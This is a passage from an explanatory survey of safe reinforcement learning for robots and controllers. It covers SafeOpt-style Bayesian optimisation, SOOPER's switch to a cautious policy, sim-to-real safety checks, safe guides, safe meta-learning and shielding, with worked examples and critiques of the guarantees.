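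The gain was therefore in speed. The comparison algorithms were just as safe, but they also used the simple kernels that had passed the check on old data, so the check may account for most of the safety. The gain in speed also required 8,000 earlier measurements. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that the method may fail to ensure safety with too little data or on a task that differs systematically from the old ones. Another possible weakness is that they collected the old data by cautious safe exploration, so the data contain only safe measurements and would not show a sudden drop just beyond the border.

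### Many dimensions, cliffs and gaps

The drone's grid had 100 values for each of two numbers, giving 10,000 combinations. Six numbers, or dimensions, would give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant that avoids the grid and works in moderately many dimensions. Data would still be scarce, because each test gives information only about nearby settings, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Rothfuss and colleagues doubt that anyone can solve this while ensuring safety, unless the problem has a simpler hidden structure. Wendl and colleagues, who instead start from a complete cautious policy, also describe safe Bayesian optimisation as limited to a few parameters.

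*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) gives up some safety to try settings that SafeOpt would exclude. Its algorithm accepts settings whose upper bound is above the threshold, but this optimistic rule is allowed only when the required probability of safety for each test is below one half. Such a low requirement might be acceptable in a simulator or for a sturdy machine, but it does not protect against permanent damage.

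Sudden drops in the score are a problem in any number of dimensions. Suppose the score falls from 2 above the threshold to 5 below it within 0.1 units. The rate of change is 70 per unit, and with $L = 70$ a margin of 2 guarantees safety for less than 0.03 units. A correct $L$ therefore makes exploration impractically slow, but a smaller one permits unsafe tests. Stenger and colleagues add that a crashed test may return no score. Giving every crash a fixed penalty is simple, but it can create an artificial jump that a Gaussian process models badly. Still, the vibration limit in Rothfuss and colleagues' experiment was far from smooth and their method never violated it, so a rough function doesn't always prevent safe exploration when there are good data from similar tasks.

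Finally, the best setting may lie on the far side of an unsafe gap. On the machine with one dial, suppose the settings from 0 to 6 and from 9 to 12 are safe and those between are not. A system that starts at 2 can widen its region only as far as 6, where the safety margin runs out. Sui and colleagues' guarantee therefore compares SafeOpt only with the best setting it can safely reach, which may be much worse than the best one overall. In one of their artificial benchmarks, Rothfuss and colleagues made the problem smaller than it would be in practice by adding a term to the safety function to connect most of the safe regions. On a real machine, somebody would have to supply a second safe starting point beyond the gap.

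## How can a cautious starting policy be improved without breaking its limits?

Widening a safe region works for a handful of numerical settings, but a neural network that controls a robot can have many thousands. For problems of that size, one can start from a complete policy that is already cautious. A new policy then acts whenever the budget allows, and the cautious one takes over before the budget runs out. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER algorithm works this way, and its guarantee covers every episode.

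### Where a cautious policy comes from

The starting policy usually comes from a simulator, where falls and crashes do no damage. But a policy that stays within its limits in simulation can exceed them in its first real episode, as happened with the walking robot on oil.

Engineers try to prevent this with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's friction, masses or motor strengths during training. But the limit usually applies to the average cost across the variants. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 on each of nine simulated floors and 40 on a tenth. Its average cost is 4, which meets a limit of 5. If the real floor is like the tenth, the first real episode has a cost of 40.

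*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies trained in simulation on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies from ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. SPiDR's own method adds a penalty to the cost wherever the randomized simulators predict different next states, so the policy learns to avoid situations where small differences in physics have large effects. These policies stayed within the limit on both machines. The four-legged robot never fell with this method, but it fell in about 88% of trials with an existing robust training method at its default settings.

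The proof behind this method holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's true error. In practice, As and colleagues estimate the penalty from disagreement among simulators, so it could be too small if the simulators are all wrong in the same way. Their method passed one test of this problem, in which the training simulator lacked some of the physics of the test environment.

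Recorded data are a second source of improvement. One can fit a model of the system to the data, train a policy inside the model, and penalise the policy wherever the model is uncertain. This keeps the policy close to situations that the data cover, but someone must first collect the data safely.

Developers can also train a policy for safety alone, before they know the task. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) call such a policy a safe guide in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*.

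### When SOOPER hands over control

SOOPER keeps a set of plausible models of how the system moves. In episode $n$, a nominal model $\mu_n$ predicts the next state for each state $s$ and action $a$, with uncertainty $\sigma_n$. A model $f$ is plausible if

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for every state and action, where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the interval. It must also have been plausible in all earlier episodes, so the set never grows.

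Ideally, SOOPER would calculate what the starting policy could cost in the worst of these models. That calculation is intractable, so it uses the nominal model and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

The sum covers taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the starting policy from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. $\lambda$ sets how cautious the estimate is, and when it is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the worst-case cost. $Q_n$ is a safety critic, a learned model that predicts future cost or the chance of failure after an action.

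Before each action, SOOPER adds $Q_n$ to the cost so far in the episode. If the total is below the budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the starting policy takes over until the episode ends. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 3 brings the total to 9, so SOOPER allows it. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 would bring the total to 11, so the starting policy takes over.

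Handing over to the starting policy is only safe if that policy can still finish the episode within the budget. The previous check ensures that it can. The total of 9 for the action SOOPER allowed already included the cost of following the starting policy from the next state onwards. If the next proposed action fails the check, handing over still leads to an expected total of at most 9. The first action has no previous check, so the argument depends on the starting policy being safe from the start. Because these are all expected costs, a single unlucky episode can still exceed the budget.

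The starting policy should take over most often in the earliest episodes, because uncertainty is greatest then. Suppose the nominal model predicts a future cost of 2 for some action, and the system has again accumulated a cost of 6. In the first episode, the uncertainty penalty might add 6, which makes the total 14 and triggers a handover. After 50 episodes with data from similar situations, the penalty might be 1, which makes the total 9, so SOOPER allows the same action. In two simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues found that the number of handovers fell during training. It could rise again if the new policy tried something unfamiliar.

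### How the new policy improves

Between real episodes, SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the switching rule would hand control to the starting policy, and the new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the starting policy would have earned from there. If this estimate is 20, the new policy learns to avoid the handover when it can earn 35 by doing so, but does better to let the starting policy take over when it could earn at most 15.

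Because these endings already account for safety, Wendl and colleagues can use ordinary reinforcement learning without a separate limit on cost. When they removed the endings, the new policy could not learn which actions would cause a handover, and costs stayed high in the same two tasks.

The new policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The best policy may look too risky at first, and SOOPER can use it only after collecting data that reduce the uncertainty. Earlier methods often collected such data in a separate phase that ignored the task. SOOPER collects the data while learning the task, although the size of the bonus needs tuning. In one simulated task, a small bonus led to too little exploration and a large one lowered the reward.

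Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. The first is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. The second limits the regret, which here is the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. It grows no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can reveal about the system. If $\Gamma$ were constant, the bound on the average loss per episode would be ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100. In reality $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the average loss is only sure to vanish if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. Even so, this improves on earlier guarantees, which allowed arbitrarily poor reward until the end of training.

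### Simulated tasks and a real race car

The main experiments used five simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, making a figure walk and driving a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained each starting policy with the penalty from *SPiDR*, then changed the dynamics before online learning began. In some tasks they changed the length of the pole, the strength of the motors or the friction. For the race car, the training simulator left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

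They compared SOOPER with another method that uses a backup policy and with two standard methods for learning under a cost limit. All of them began from the same starting policy, and the team ran each experiment with five random seeds. In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training and matched or beat the reward of every other method that stayed within the budget. The team measured safety by the largest cost at any point in training, so good behaviour later couldn't make up for a bad start. However, each cost was an average over 128 runs, which could hide an occasional bad run.

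Standard constrained methods can far exceed their limits on hard tasks. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), one such method ended up at 0.96 falls per episode on a simulated four-legged robot, about 19 times its limit of 0.05. The robot fell less often with a method that had no limit.

For the offline-data test, Wendl and colleagues collected 2 million transitions (single steps from one state to the next) in a simulated navigation task and trained a pessimistic starting policy on these data alone. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and earned more reward than the other methods.

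SOOPER then learned directly on a real remote-controlled car, starting from a policy that came from a simulator. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It was controlled by 60 decisions per second, with delays in both its actuators and its position measurements. Collisions counted towards a safety limit, and they counted more when the car had more kinetic energy. Over five seeds, the reward roughly doubled, and the collision total stayed within the limit throughout learning.

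In a repeat of the experiment, the starting policy was trained on 25,000 real transitions, or about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved the reward within the limit. However, a policy from the simulator drove the car to collect these data, so even the offline version relied on that policy being safe enough to use.

The starting policy also helps the system learn. Wendl and colleagues made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by halving its size. A backup policy that only braked kept the robot safe but led to slower learning than SOOPER. Versions that trained the new policy from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 episodes, even when they had a safe policy to fall back on.

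### Is the starting policy really safe?

SOOPER's guarantee assumes that the starting policy stays within the budget on the real system. If the policy's true expected cost is 14 and the budget is 10, switching to it at the first step gives an expected cost of 14. The switching rule can't prevent this because it can only switch to the starting policy.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as the two-world argument shows. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the simulator's error has a known limit, and that at least one policy stays within the budget, with some margin, on every system this limit allows. The limit is hard to choose. If it's too small, the real system may lie outside it, but if it's too large, the only policy that qualifies may be one that does nothing useful. In simulated experiments, researchers create the error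 themselves and can make the starting policy cautious enough to cope with it, but on a real machine they have to estimate the error.

Testing the starting policy on the real system would help, but those tests are also first attempts. A short run of successes, like the drone's 30 flights, can't rule out a substantial failure rate.

Later policies are easier to check. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, check a new policy using data recorded while a safe policy runs the real system. They give more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often, and less to those it would take less often. Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, at costs of 1 and 6, for an average cost of 2. A new policy that reversed these percentages would have an average cost of 5, which can be estimated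 from the recorded data before the new policy is used.

A new policy is used only if a cautious upper bound on its cost is within the limit. A bad simulator can't weaken this guarantee, but the test may need more real data. Tangri and Calliess also divide a fixed probability of error among all future tests, so the total risk of error stays limited however many policies they test.

This method can't assess actions that the safe policy never takes, since there are no recordings of them. Over long episodes the weights multiply and can become very large, so the method caps them. Capping them can make the cost look lower than it is. The first policy must still be safe, either by design or according to a test on its own real runs.

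### How much of the proof applies to neural networks

The version of SOOPER in the experiments differs from the one in the theorems. The theorems assume that the true dynamics stay within the plausible set, which requires a known bound on how complicated those dynamics are. This is the bound $B$ from safe Bayesian optimisation, and it's no easier to choose here. The experiments use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to make the same predictions, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. In situations missing from their training data, the networks could all agree on a wrong prediction, and the method would then underestimate the uncertainty.

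The penalty $\lambda$ differs as well. The first theorem sets it to

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the system's random noise, and $\bar{C}$ is a constant at least as large as the highest cost per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar{C} = 1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 at a single step would then add almost 6 to the predicted cost, which is more than half of a budget of 10. The starting policy would be in control almost all the time. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is a setting to tune, and lower values earned more reward in a simulated test.

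The experiments measured undiscounted cost, which is a stricter measure than the discounted cost that the theorems limit. When $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces the cost of a collision at step 200 to about 13% of its full value.

Vignola and colleagues, whose team overlaps with SOOPER's, criticise earlier methods, including SOOPER, for being too conservative and needing careful tuning of exploration bonuses. Their algorithm draws sample models and requires each policy to meet a tightened limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the real system, so a policy that is safe in every sample is probably safe in reality. The proof covers Gaussian process models and can require very many samples, although far fewer were enough in the experiments. For larger problems they too use neural networks, so much of the gap between proof and practice remains.

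In practice, similar methods can reduce failures without eliminating them. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a safety critic and a recovery policy from demonstrations, including some of failures, and used them while a real robot arm improved at three tasks. Failures that needed human intervention fell by 73.1% on average.

### A guide that knows safety but not the task

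Yang and colleagues' guide learns in a simulator or laboratory, where it receives a signal for unsafe behaviour but not the reward for the eventual task. A policy trained only to avoid unsafe behaviour might barely move, so the guide is also rewarded for the distance it covers at each step. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. The student receives extra reward for imitating the guide while its behaviour is unsafe, and this extra reward shrinks as the student becomes safer.

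The student controls each episode until the first step with a cost, after which the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. Unlike SOOPER's rule, which predicts cost before each action, this rule reacts only after some harm has happened. That can work when the budget allows a few minor collisions, but it would be useless if the first mistake were fatal.

In tests on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten seeds each, the method stayed within the limits throughout training. Only one other method did the same, and it had an expert already trained on the real task. Learning from scratch broke the limits early on. Pre-training a policy and then adapting it to the new task didn't make it safer, so a safe starting point isn't enough if learning can immediately change it.

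Yang and colleagues also prove that a guide that is safe in training is safe on the real task. The proof assumes that everything relevant to safety works the same way in both, and they acknowledge that the guide may not help if it doesn't.

### When the real system behaves differently

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop this assumption. They disturb the guide's actions during training, so it learns to stay safe even when its actions don't have quite the intended effect. They prove that if the guide is safe across a wide enough range of dynamics in training, it will be safe on the real system. But they give no general way to calculate how much disturbance is enough, and there may be no policy that is safe across the whole range.

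The next test varied the robot's mass and friction from half to one and a half times their training values, which gave 64 combinations. The table shows each guide's cost in its worst combination. The noise level is the weight of random noise in each action.

| Noise level in training | Task 1 (budget 5) | Task 2 (budget 8) | Task 3 (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
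| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |

Noise made an enormous difference in the first task, but results in the other tasks were mixed. In the third task, the guide with the highest noise level shown here did worse than the one with no noise. Zubia and colleagues warn that these figures come from a single batch of guides, so they don't show which noise level is best.

For a full training run, the researchers chose the second task with a heavy robot and low friction, the hardest combination for the average guide. The student's training was almost completely safe from the first 2,000 steps when the guide had been trained at a noise level of 0.29, but not when the guide had been trained without noise.

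A guide that is safe by itself may still be bad at rescuing a student. In the first task, the guide trained at a noise level of 0.29 coped well alone, but it did very little to protect a student for some combinations of mass and friction. One likely reason is that the student gets into situations the guide would have avoided, such as moving fast towards an obstacle on a slippery floor, and the guide may take over too late to stop. SOOPER's rule is meant to prevent this by estimating, before each action, how safe the starting policy would be if it took over from the resulting state, but the estimate can be wrong if the learned model is wrong.

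## How much can be learned from related tasks?

A guide that has learned to be safe in one setting can help in another only if the two are similar enough. One way to prepare for a wider range of settings is to train on a family of related tasks. In safe meta-learning, the system first practises on many tasks where breaking a limit does no harm, usually in a simulator. It then has to adapt, with little data, to a new task where violations do matter.

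From earlier tasks, the system can learn what tends to earn reward, so that it needs fewer episodes, and what tends to be dangerous, so that those episodes do less damage. Faster learning is easy to mistake for safer learning. In Rothfuss and colleagues' work on tuning controllers, for example, the detailed prior from earlier tasks mostly made learning faster.

### Actions that were bad in every earlier task

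Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, look for actions that were bad in every task the system already knows. The tasks share the same states, actions and physics, and differ only in what is rewarded, such as a robot reaching a particular place. For each known task, they calculate how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state. They then use the actions that are much worse in every task, such as driving into a wall, to learn a prior.

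When random exploration on a new task suggests an action that the prior rates as worse than average, the system replaces it 95% of the time with a random action rated average or better. Nobody has to write a cost function for this. But the prior's estimate of danger is based on reward, so it can miss an action that is harmful in only one of the earlier tasks.

Karimpanal and colleagues also calculate how much a prior helps. Suppose a state has $|A|$ actions, of which $U$ are unsafe, and the system consults the prior with probability $\rho$. Let $C$ be the probability that the prior doesn't mistake an unsafe action for a safe one. Compared with purely random exploration, the prior multiplies the chance of an unsafe exploratory action by

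$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C - U)}{|A| - U}.$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and $\rho = 0.95$, a perfect prior reduces the chance of taking the unsafe action to 5% of its former value. A prior with $C = 0.9$ reduces it to about 18%. At $C = 0.25$ the prior makes no difference, and a prior that is always wrong raises the chance by about 32%.

The prior reduced collisions in a simulated maze with four known tasks, especially early in learning, and in a harder navigation task with 12 hazards. A standard method with a cost limit was much safer than the prior in the harder task, but it had access to the cost function and the prior did not.

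When the team then changed the maze by adding or removing some obstacles, the old prior was still a useful starting point for learning a new one. But when they shifted most of the obstacles two units up and to the right, starting from the old prior was slightly worse than starting from nothing. They measured learning error in this test, not collisions, but a system that trusted the old prior would presumably have avoided some free cells and driven into some of the new obstacles.

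### Which policies do the guarantees cover?

Later methods treat each task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with its own budget and prove results about the costs. As with learning on a single task, it matters which policies must stay within the budget, but it also matters on which tasks they must do so.

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit an average over tasks. The tasks arrive one after another, and experience with the earlier ones determines the starting policy and learning rate for the next. For each task, they take the expected cost of the final policy minus the budget. In an idealised version, where the best policy for each task becomes known afterwards, the average of these differences grows no faster than

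$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of learning steps per task and $T$ is the number of tasks. $D$ measures how far the best policies for the different tasks are from a single shared starting policy. If $D$ is 0, the second square root falls from about 0.21 after 100 tasks to 0.03 after 10,000. If $D^2$ is 0.25, it never falls below 0.5, however many tasks the system has seen.

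Tasks that stay below the budget can offset one that goes far above it, as with an average over episodes. The measure also excludes what happened on each task before the final policy.

In *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, Cho and Sun (2023) apply the safety limit to the adapted policy, the policy the system has after a few updates on a task. During training, they look for a starting policy from which these updates lead to high reward within the limit. Each update relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the current policy. Cho and Sun note that an update may therefore exceed the limit, in which case the algorithm has to search for a smaller step. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) object that this approach doesn't address safe exploration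 on the new task. The episodes used to produce a safe adapted policy may themselves be unsafe.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, cover every adaptation step. They require the starting policy to meet the limit on every task in the family, and they design the update so that each new policy meets it too. With one cost limit, the updated policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

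$$\exp\!\Big(f(s,a) + \frac{A(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the starting policy's score for the action. $A$ is how much more reward the action brings than the starting policy gets on average from that state, and $A_c$ is the same comparison for cost. The multiplier $u$ is larger when the limit is harder to meet, and $\eta$ controls how far the policy moves.

Reward trades off against strict safety. If Xu and Zhu allow no violation, they can prove only that the adapted policy does nearly as well, on average, as the best policy under a tighter limit. They can compare it with the best policy under the real limit, but then the adapted policy may exceed that limit by an amount that depends on the task family.

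According to Ni and Kamgarpour, this guarantee assumes that the test task is known. This matters because $A$ and $A_c$ in the formula are properties of the new task, so a real system would have to estimate them from its own episodes there. The starting policy can collect these episodes safely, but errors in the estimates could still make the next policy unsafe.

### A shared safe policy and a library of candidates

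Ni and Kamgarpour's method works on an unknown task and covers every policy the system uses. Its main assumption is that a single policy stays within the limit by some safety margin $\xi$ on every task in the family.

Their algorithm first samples many tasks in the simulator and chooses a smaller set of representatives. Nearly every task in the family should be within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a representative. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in their rewards, costs, starting conditions or transition probabilities. For each representative, the algorithm computes a near-optimal policy and stores it in a library, along with its expected reward and cost.

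The algorithm also computes one cautious policy that is safe on all the representatives. One method, developed by Xu and Zhu, repeatedly improves a policy on the task whose safety constraints it currently violates most. The library also records how this policy performs on each representative.

On the new task, the algorithm does the following:

1. It selects the candidate from the library with the highest predicted reward.
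2. It runs only the shared safe policy and compares the results with those the library predicts for that policy on the candidate's task.
3. If the difference is too large to blame on chance or small errors in the library, it removes the candidate and returns to step 1.
4. If the results still agree after enough episodes, it mixes the candidate with the safe policy, giving the candidate a small weight.
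5. It tests the mixture in the same way and raises the weight in stages. A candidate that fails at any stage is out, and the next one starts again with a weight of zero.

This lets the algorithm reject some wrong candidates before running them. For example, if the safe policy was expected to earn a reward of 6 on slippery floors but earns 8, the floor is probably not slippery, and a policy for slippery floors is the wrong choice.

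### How large can the first weight be?

Ni and Kamgarpour give each step a safety score between −1 and 1 and require the expected discounted total to be at least 0. With a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, the total lies between −10 and 10. A safety margin of 2 means the shared safe policy has an expected total of at least 2 on every task, which is equivalent to an expected cost at least 2 below the budget.

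Suppose the library predicts a margin of exactly 2 on the candidate's task. Ignoring estimation error from training, the candidate's first weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{2 + 2/(1-\gamma)} = \frac{2}{2+20} \approx 9\%.$$

The 2 in $2/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the limited accuracy of the tests. By this stage the tests have confirmed only half the predicted margin, so the safe policy's total is sure to be at least 1. The candidate's total could be as low as −10. The mixture is sure to be safe if $(1-\alpha) \times 1 - \alpha \times 10 \ge 0$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 1/11.

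Each further round of successful tests multiplies the odds in favour of the candidate by 1.5. The candidate's weight rises to 13%, 18% and 25%, and passes 50% at the seventh step. The weight can rise because each round also provides evidence about the candidate, so the algorithm no longer has to assume the worst case.

However, the tests take a long time. In the proof, the safe policy must run alone for at least

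$$\frac{32 \ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,v^2}$$

episodes, where $K$ is the planned number of episodes, $\delta$ sets the allowed probability of error and $v$ is the predicted margin. With $K = 100{,}000$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $v = 2$, this is about 15,800 episodes. Later rounds can take even longer. If the candidate is expected to use its whole budget, a mixture with equal weights has a predicted margin of 1, and testing it takes four times as many episodes.

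So the first episodes on a new task are as safe as the shared safe policy and earn no more reward than it does. Related tasks have made these episodes safer only by helping to find that policy.

### One policy per episode

The algorithm mixes the two policies by choosing one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. If the candidate has a weight of 9%, it runs alone in about one episode in 11. The mixture's expected cost is therefore easy to calculate as the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs.

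It also means the guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose the safe policy's true total on the new task is 2 and the candidate's is −10. The mixture's expected total is $(10 \times 2 - 10)/11 \approx 0.9$, so it counts as safe, but one episode in 11 is as unsafe as possible. That episode could be the first one after the weight rises above zero.

SOOPER can hand control back to its cautious policy during an episode, whereas once Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm has picked the candidate policy, it runs that policy until the episode ends.

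### How many tasks represent the family?

The covering number $\mathcal{C}$ is the smallest number of representatives such that at least a share $1-\delta$ of the family lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. If the tasks differ in one parameter that ranges from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ten representatives are enough. Two such parameters require about 100, and six require about a million. Fewer are needed if most of the tasks are close together, even when the family is infinite.

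Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy on the new task is safe in expectation and the regret over $K$ episodes grows no faster than

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal{C}K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi} + \frac{\varepsilon K}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\xi},$$

leaving aside constants and logarithms. The part with the square root is the price of finding the right candidate, and its average per episode shrinks to zero. The other part is a small loss in every episode, which remains because no policy in the library fits the new task perfectly. A finer library reduces this loss but needs more representatives.

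The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 2, $\varepsilon$ must be at most about 0.0013, so the new task must match a representative to within about 0.13 percentage points in the probability of any next state. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most $26\delta + 9\delta \ln \mathcal{C}$. To keep this below 7% when $\mathcal{C} = 100$, $\delta$ must be about 0.001, and the training phase then starts by sampling about 48 million tasks. That might be possible in a very simple simulator, but probably not in a detailed model of a robot.

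Could a better algorithm get by with less data from the new task? Not in the worst case. To find a safe policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}$$

samples, where the covering number now refers to a finer distance of $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. They prove a matching lower bound, which means that on some task families every algorithm needs at least this much data, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the safety margin makes the bound at least four times as large.

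The proof of the lower bound uses a task with many gates, each at the end of its own path. Each other task in the family differs from it only in one probability behind one of the gates. Checking one gate gives no information about the others, so the amount of data must grow with the number of gates. The bound holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

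### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a simulated 7 × 7 grid, where the system had to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The tasks differed only in noise, the probability (from 0 to 0.5) that a random move replaced the intended one. The best route was a short one between two columns containing unsafe cells when there was little noise, and a longer one around the edge when there was more.

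A shared safe policy was easy to find here because any policy that is safe at the highest noise level is also safe at the lower ones, so the researchers computed the best policy for a noise level of 0.5. They then ran the algorithm on ten test tasks, with noise levels drawn from a distribution centred on 0.3, and compared the algorithm with Xu and Zhu's method and with two methods that had no training phase.

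All four methods stayed within the limit, and Ni and Kamgarpour's had about 50% less regret than the best of the others. But all four started from the same safe policy, so the experiment mainly shows that the library made learning faster and doesn't show that the library made it safer.

The limit was also on expected cost. A step in an unsafe cell cost 10, the discount factor was 0.9, and the budget was 1.5. One such step after five moves has a discounted cost of $10 \times 0.9^5 \approx 5.9$, so a policy could make this mistake in about a quarter of its episodes and still meet the limit.

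### When training on related tasks doesn't help

If the task family is wide and varies in many ways, the library saves little data. The best comparable guarantee without a training phase depends on the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 49² × 4 = 9,604 for the grid, with an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10. If we ignore constants, the library therefore loses its advantage when the covering number reaches about 96,000. With representatives that each cover 0.05 on either side, a family with five parameters already needs about 100,000, and the theorem requires much finer coverage than that. The shared safe policy would still protect the early episodes, but the system would learn no faster than without the library.

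The problem is more serious if the new task is outside the family. The shared safe policy may then be unsafe from the first step, as the walking robot's policy was on oil. Ni and Kamgarpour leave this case to future work. Their tests could give some warning, since the safe policy's results might not match the predictions for any task in the library. But the system would have to run the policy for a while before the tests could show this, and it could cause harm in that time.

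There may also be no policy that is safe on every task. If the system has to choose between two actions, and each is fatal in half the tasks, the two-world argument still applies, and practising on a million such tasks wouldn't help. For driving tasks, Ni and Kamgarpour's assumption requires that a single policy avoid collisions in all of them. If one of the tasks has a road with no grip, the only such policy may be to stay parked. Designers can leave out the hardest tasks so that a useful safe policy exists, but then the guarantee doesn't cover those tasks.

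### Planning for what the system may learn

Ni and Kamgarpour's shared safe policy depends only on the current state, so it doesn't change as the system learns about its task. A policy that also depends on what has happened so far could be cautious at first and less cautious once the system has ruled out the dangerous tasks. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) plan this way in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, combining the physical state with a belief that assigns a probability to each task the system might be facing. The same position on a track can then be safe if the system has learned that the road is dry and unsafe if it hasn't.

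They also want the system to be safe at every state it visits, and they criticise earlier methods for limiting only the expected cost. Their safety value $Q(s,a)$ is the probability that the system never enters an unsafe state if it takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Here $s$ includes both the physical state and the belief. The value satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = g(s)\sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s_o, a'),$$

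where $g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The sum covers everything the system might observe next, and $s_o$ is the new state and belief after observation $o$. Because the belief changes with each observation, the calculation gives credit to actions that reveal which task the system is in.

In the two-world problem, with both worlds equally likely, a system that has to choose immediately has a 50% chance of survival. If it can first do a harmless test that identifies the right world 90% of the time, it can then choose the action that is 90% likely to be safe, so the test has a safety value of 0.9. The test leaves the system where it was and changes only its belief about which world it is in.

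The calculation also depends on starting with the right probabilities. If training never included the true task, the system may become confident that it is facing a different one.

Computing exact beliefs is too hard for most real systems. In their practical algorithm, Li and colleagues therefore use one neural network to summarise the history and another as a safety critic, and train both across the whole family. If the critic rates a proposed action as too dangerous, a policy trained only for safety chooses a different one. The networks don't change on the new task, so the system adapts only through its growing history.

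Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated two-legged running robot. In one experiment, the robot had to run either forwards or backwards without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, with 100 target speeds for training and 30 for testing. A standard meta-learning method earned high reward but often broke the speed limit. Adding a limit on expected cost reduced the violations, but not to near zero. Li and colleagues' algorithm had almost no violations in either experiment, over three random seeds, and its reward was competitive.

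These are good results, but they don't really test the main idea. Within each experiment, only the reward changed between tasks. The speed limit and the physics stayed the same, so the robot didn't need to work out which task it was in to know what was unsafe. A harder test would vary the limit or the friction, so that a speed that is safe on one task causes a fall on another. The results also don't separate out the robot's first steps on a new task, when it is least certain which task it is in.

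Li and colleagues didn't directly compare their method with the methods of Khattar and colleagues, Cho and Sun, and Xu and Zhu, which have guarantees for adaptation, because they couldn't get satisfactory performance from these methods with the amount of data they allowed. Their own proofs assume exact beliefs and a finite number of states, so the proofs don't cover the neural networks in the experiments.

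## Can unsafe actions be blocked before the system has learned?

Li and colleagues' critic blocks actions it rates as too dangerous, but it first had to be trained on a family of simulated tasks. A shield can block dangerous actions without any training if somebody can already describe how the danger arises. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one. Before learning starts, a computer works out which actions are safe in each situation, so the shield works as well in the first episode as in the last.

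### Solving a game in advance

The method needs a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. Designers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at every step or at the next one. The rule must be that something bad never happens, for example that a tank never overflows. The model, or abstraction, groups the environment's states coarsely and lists what could happen after each action. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

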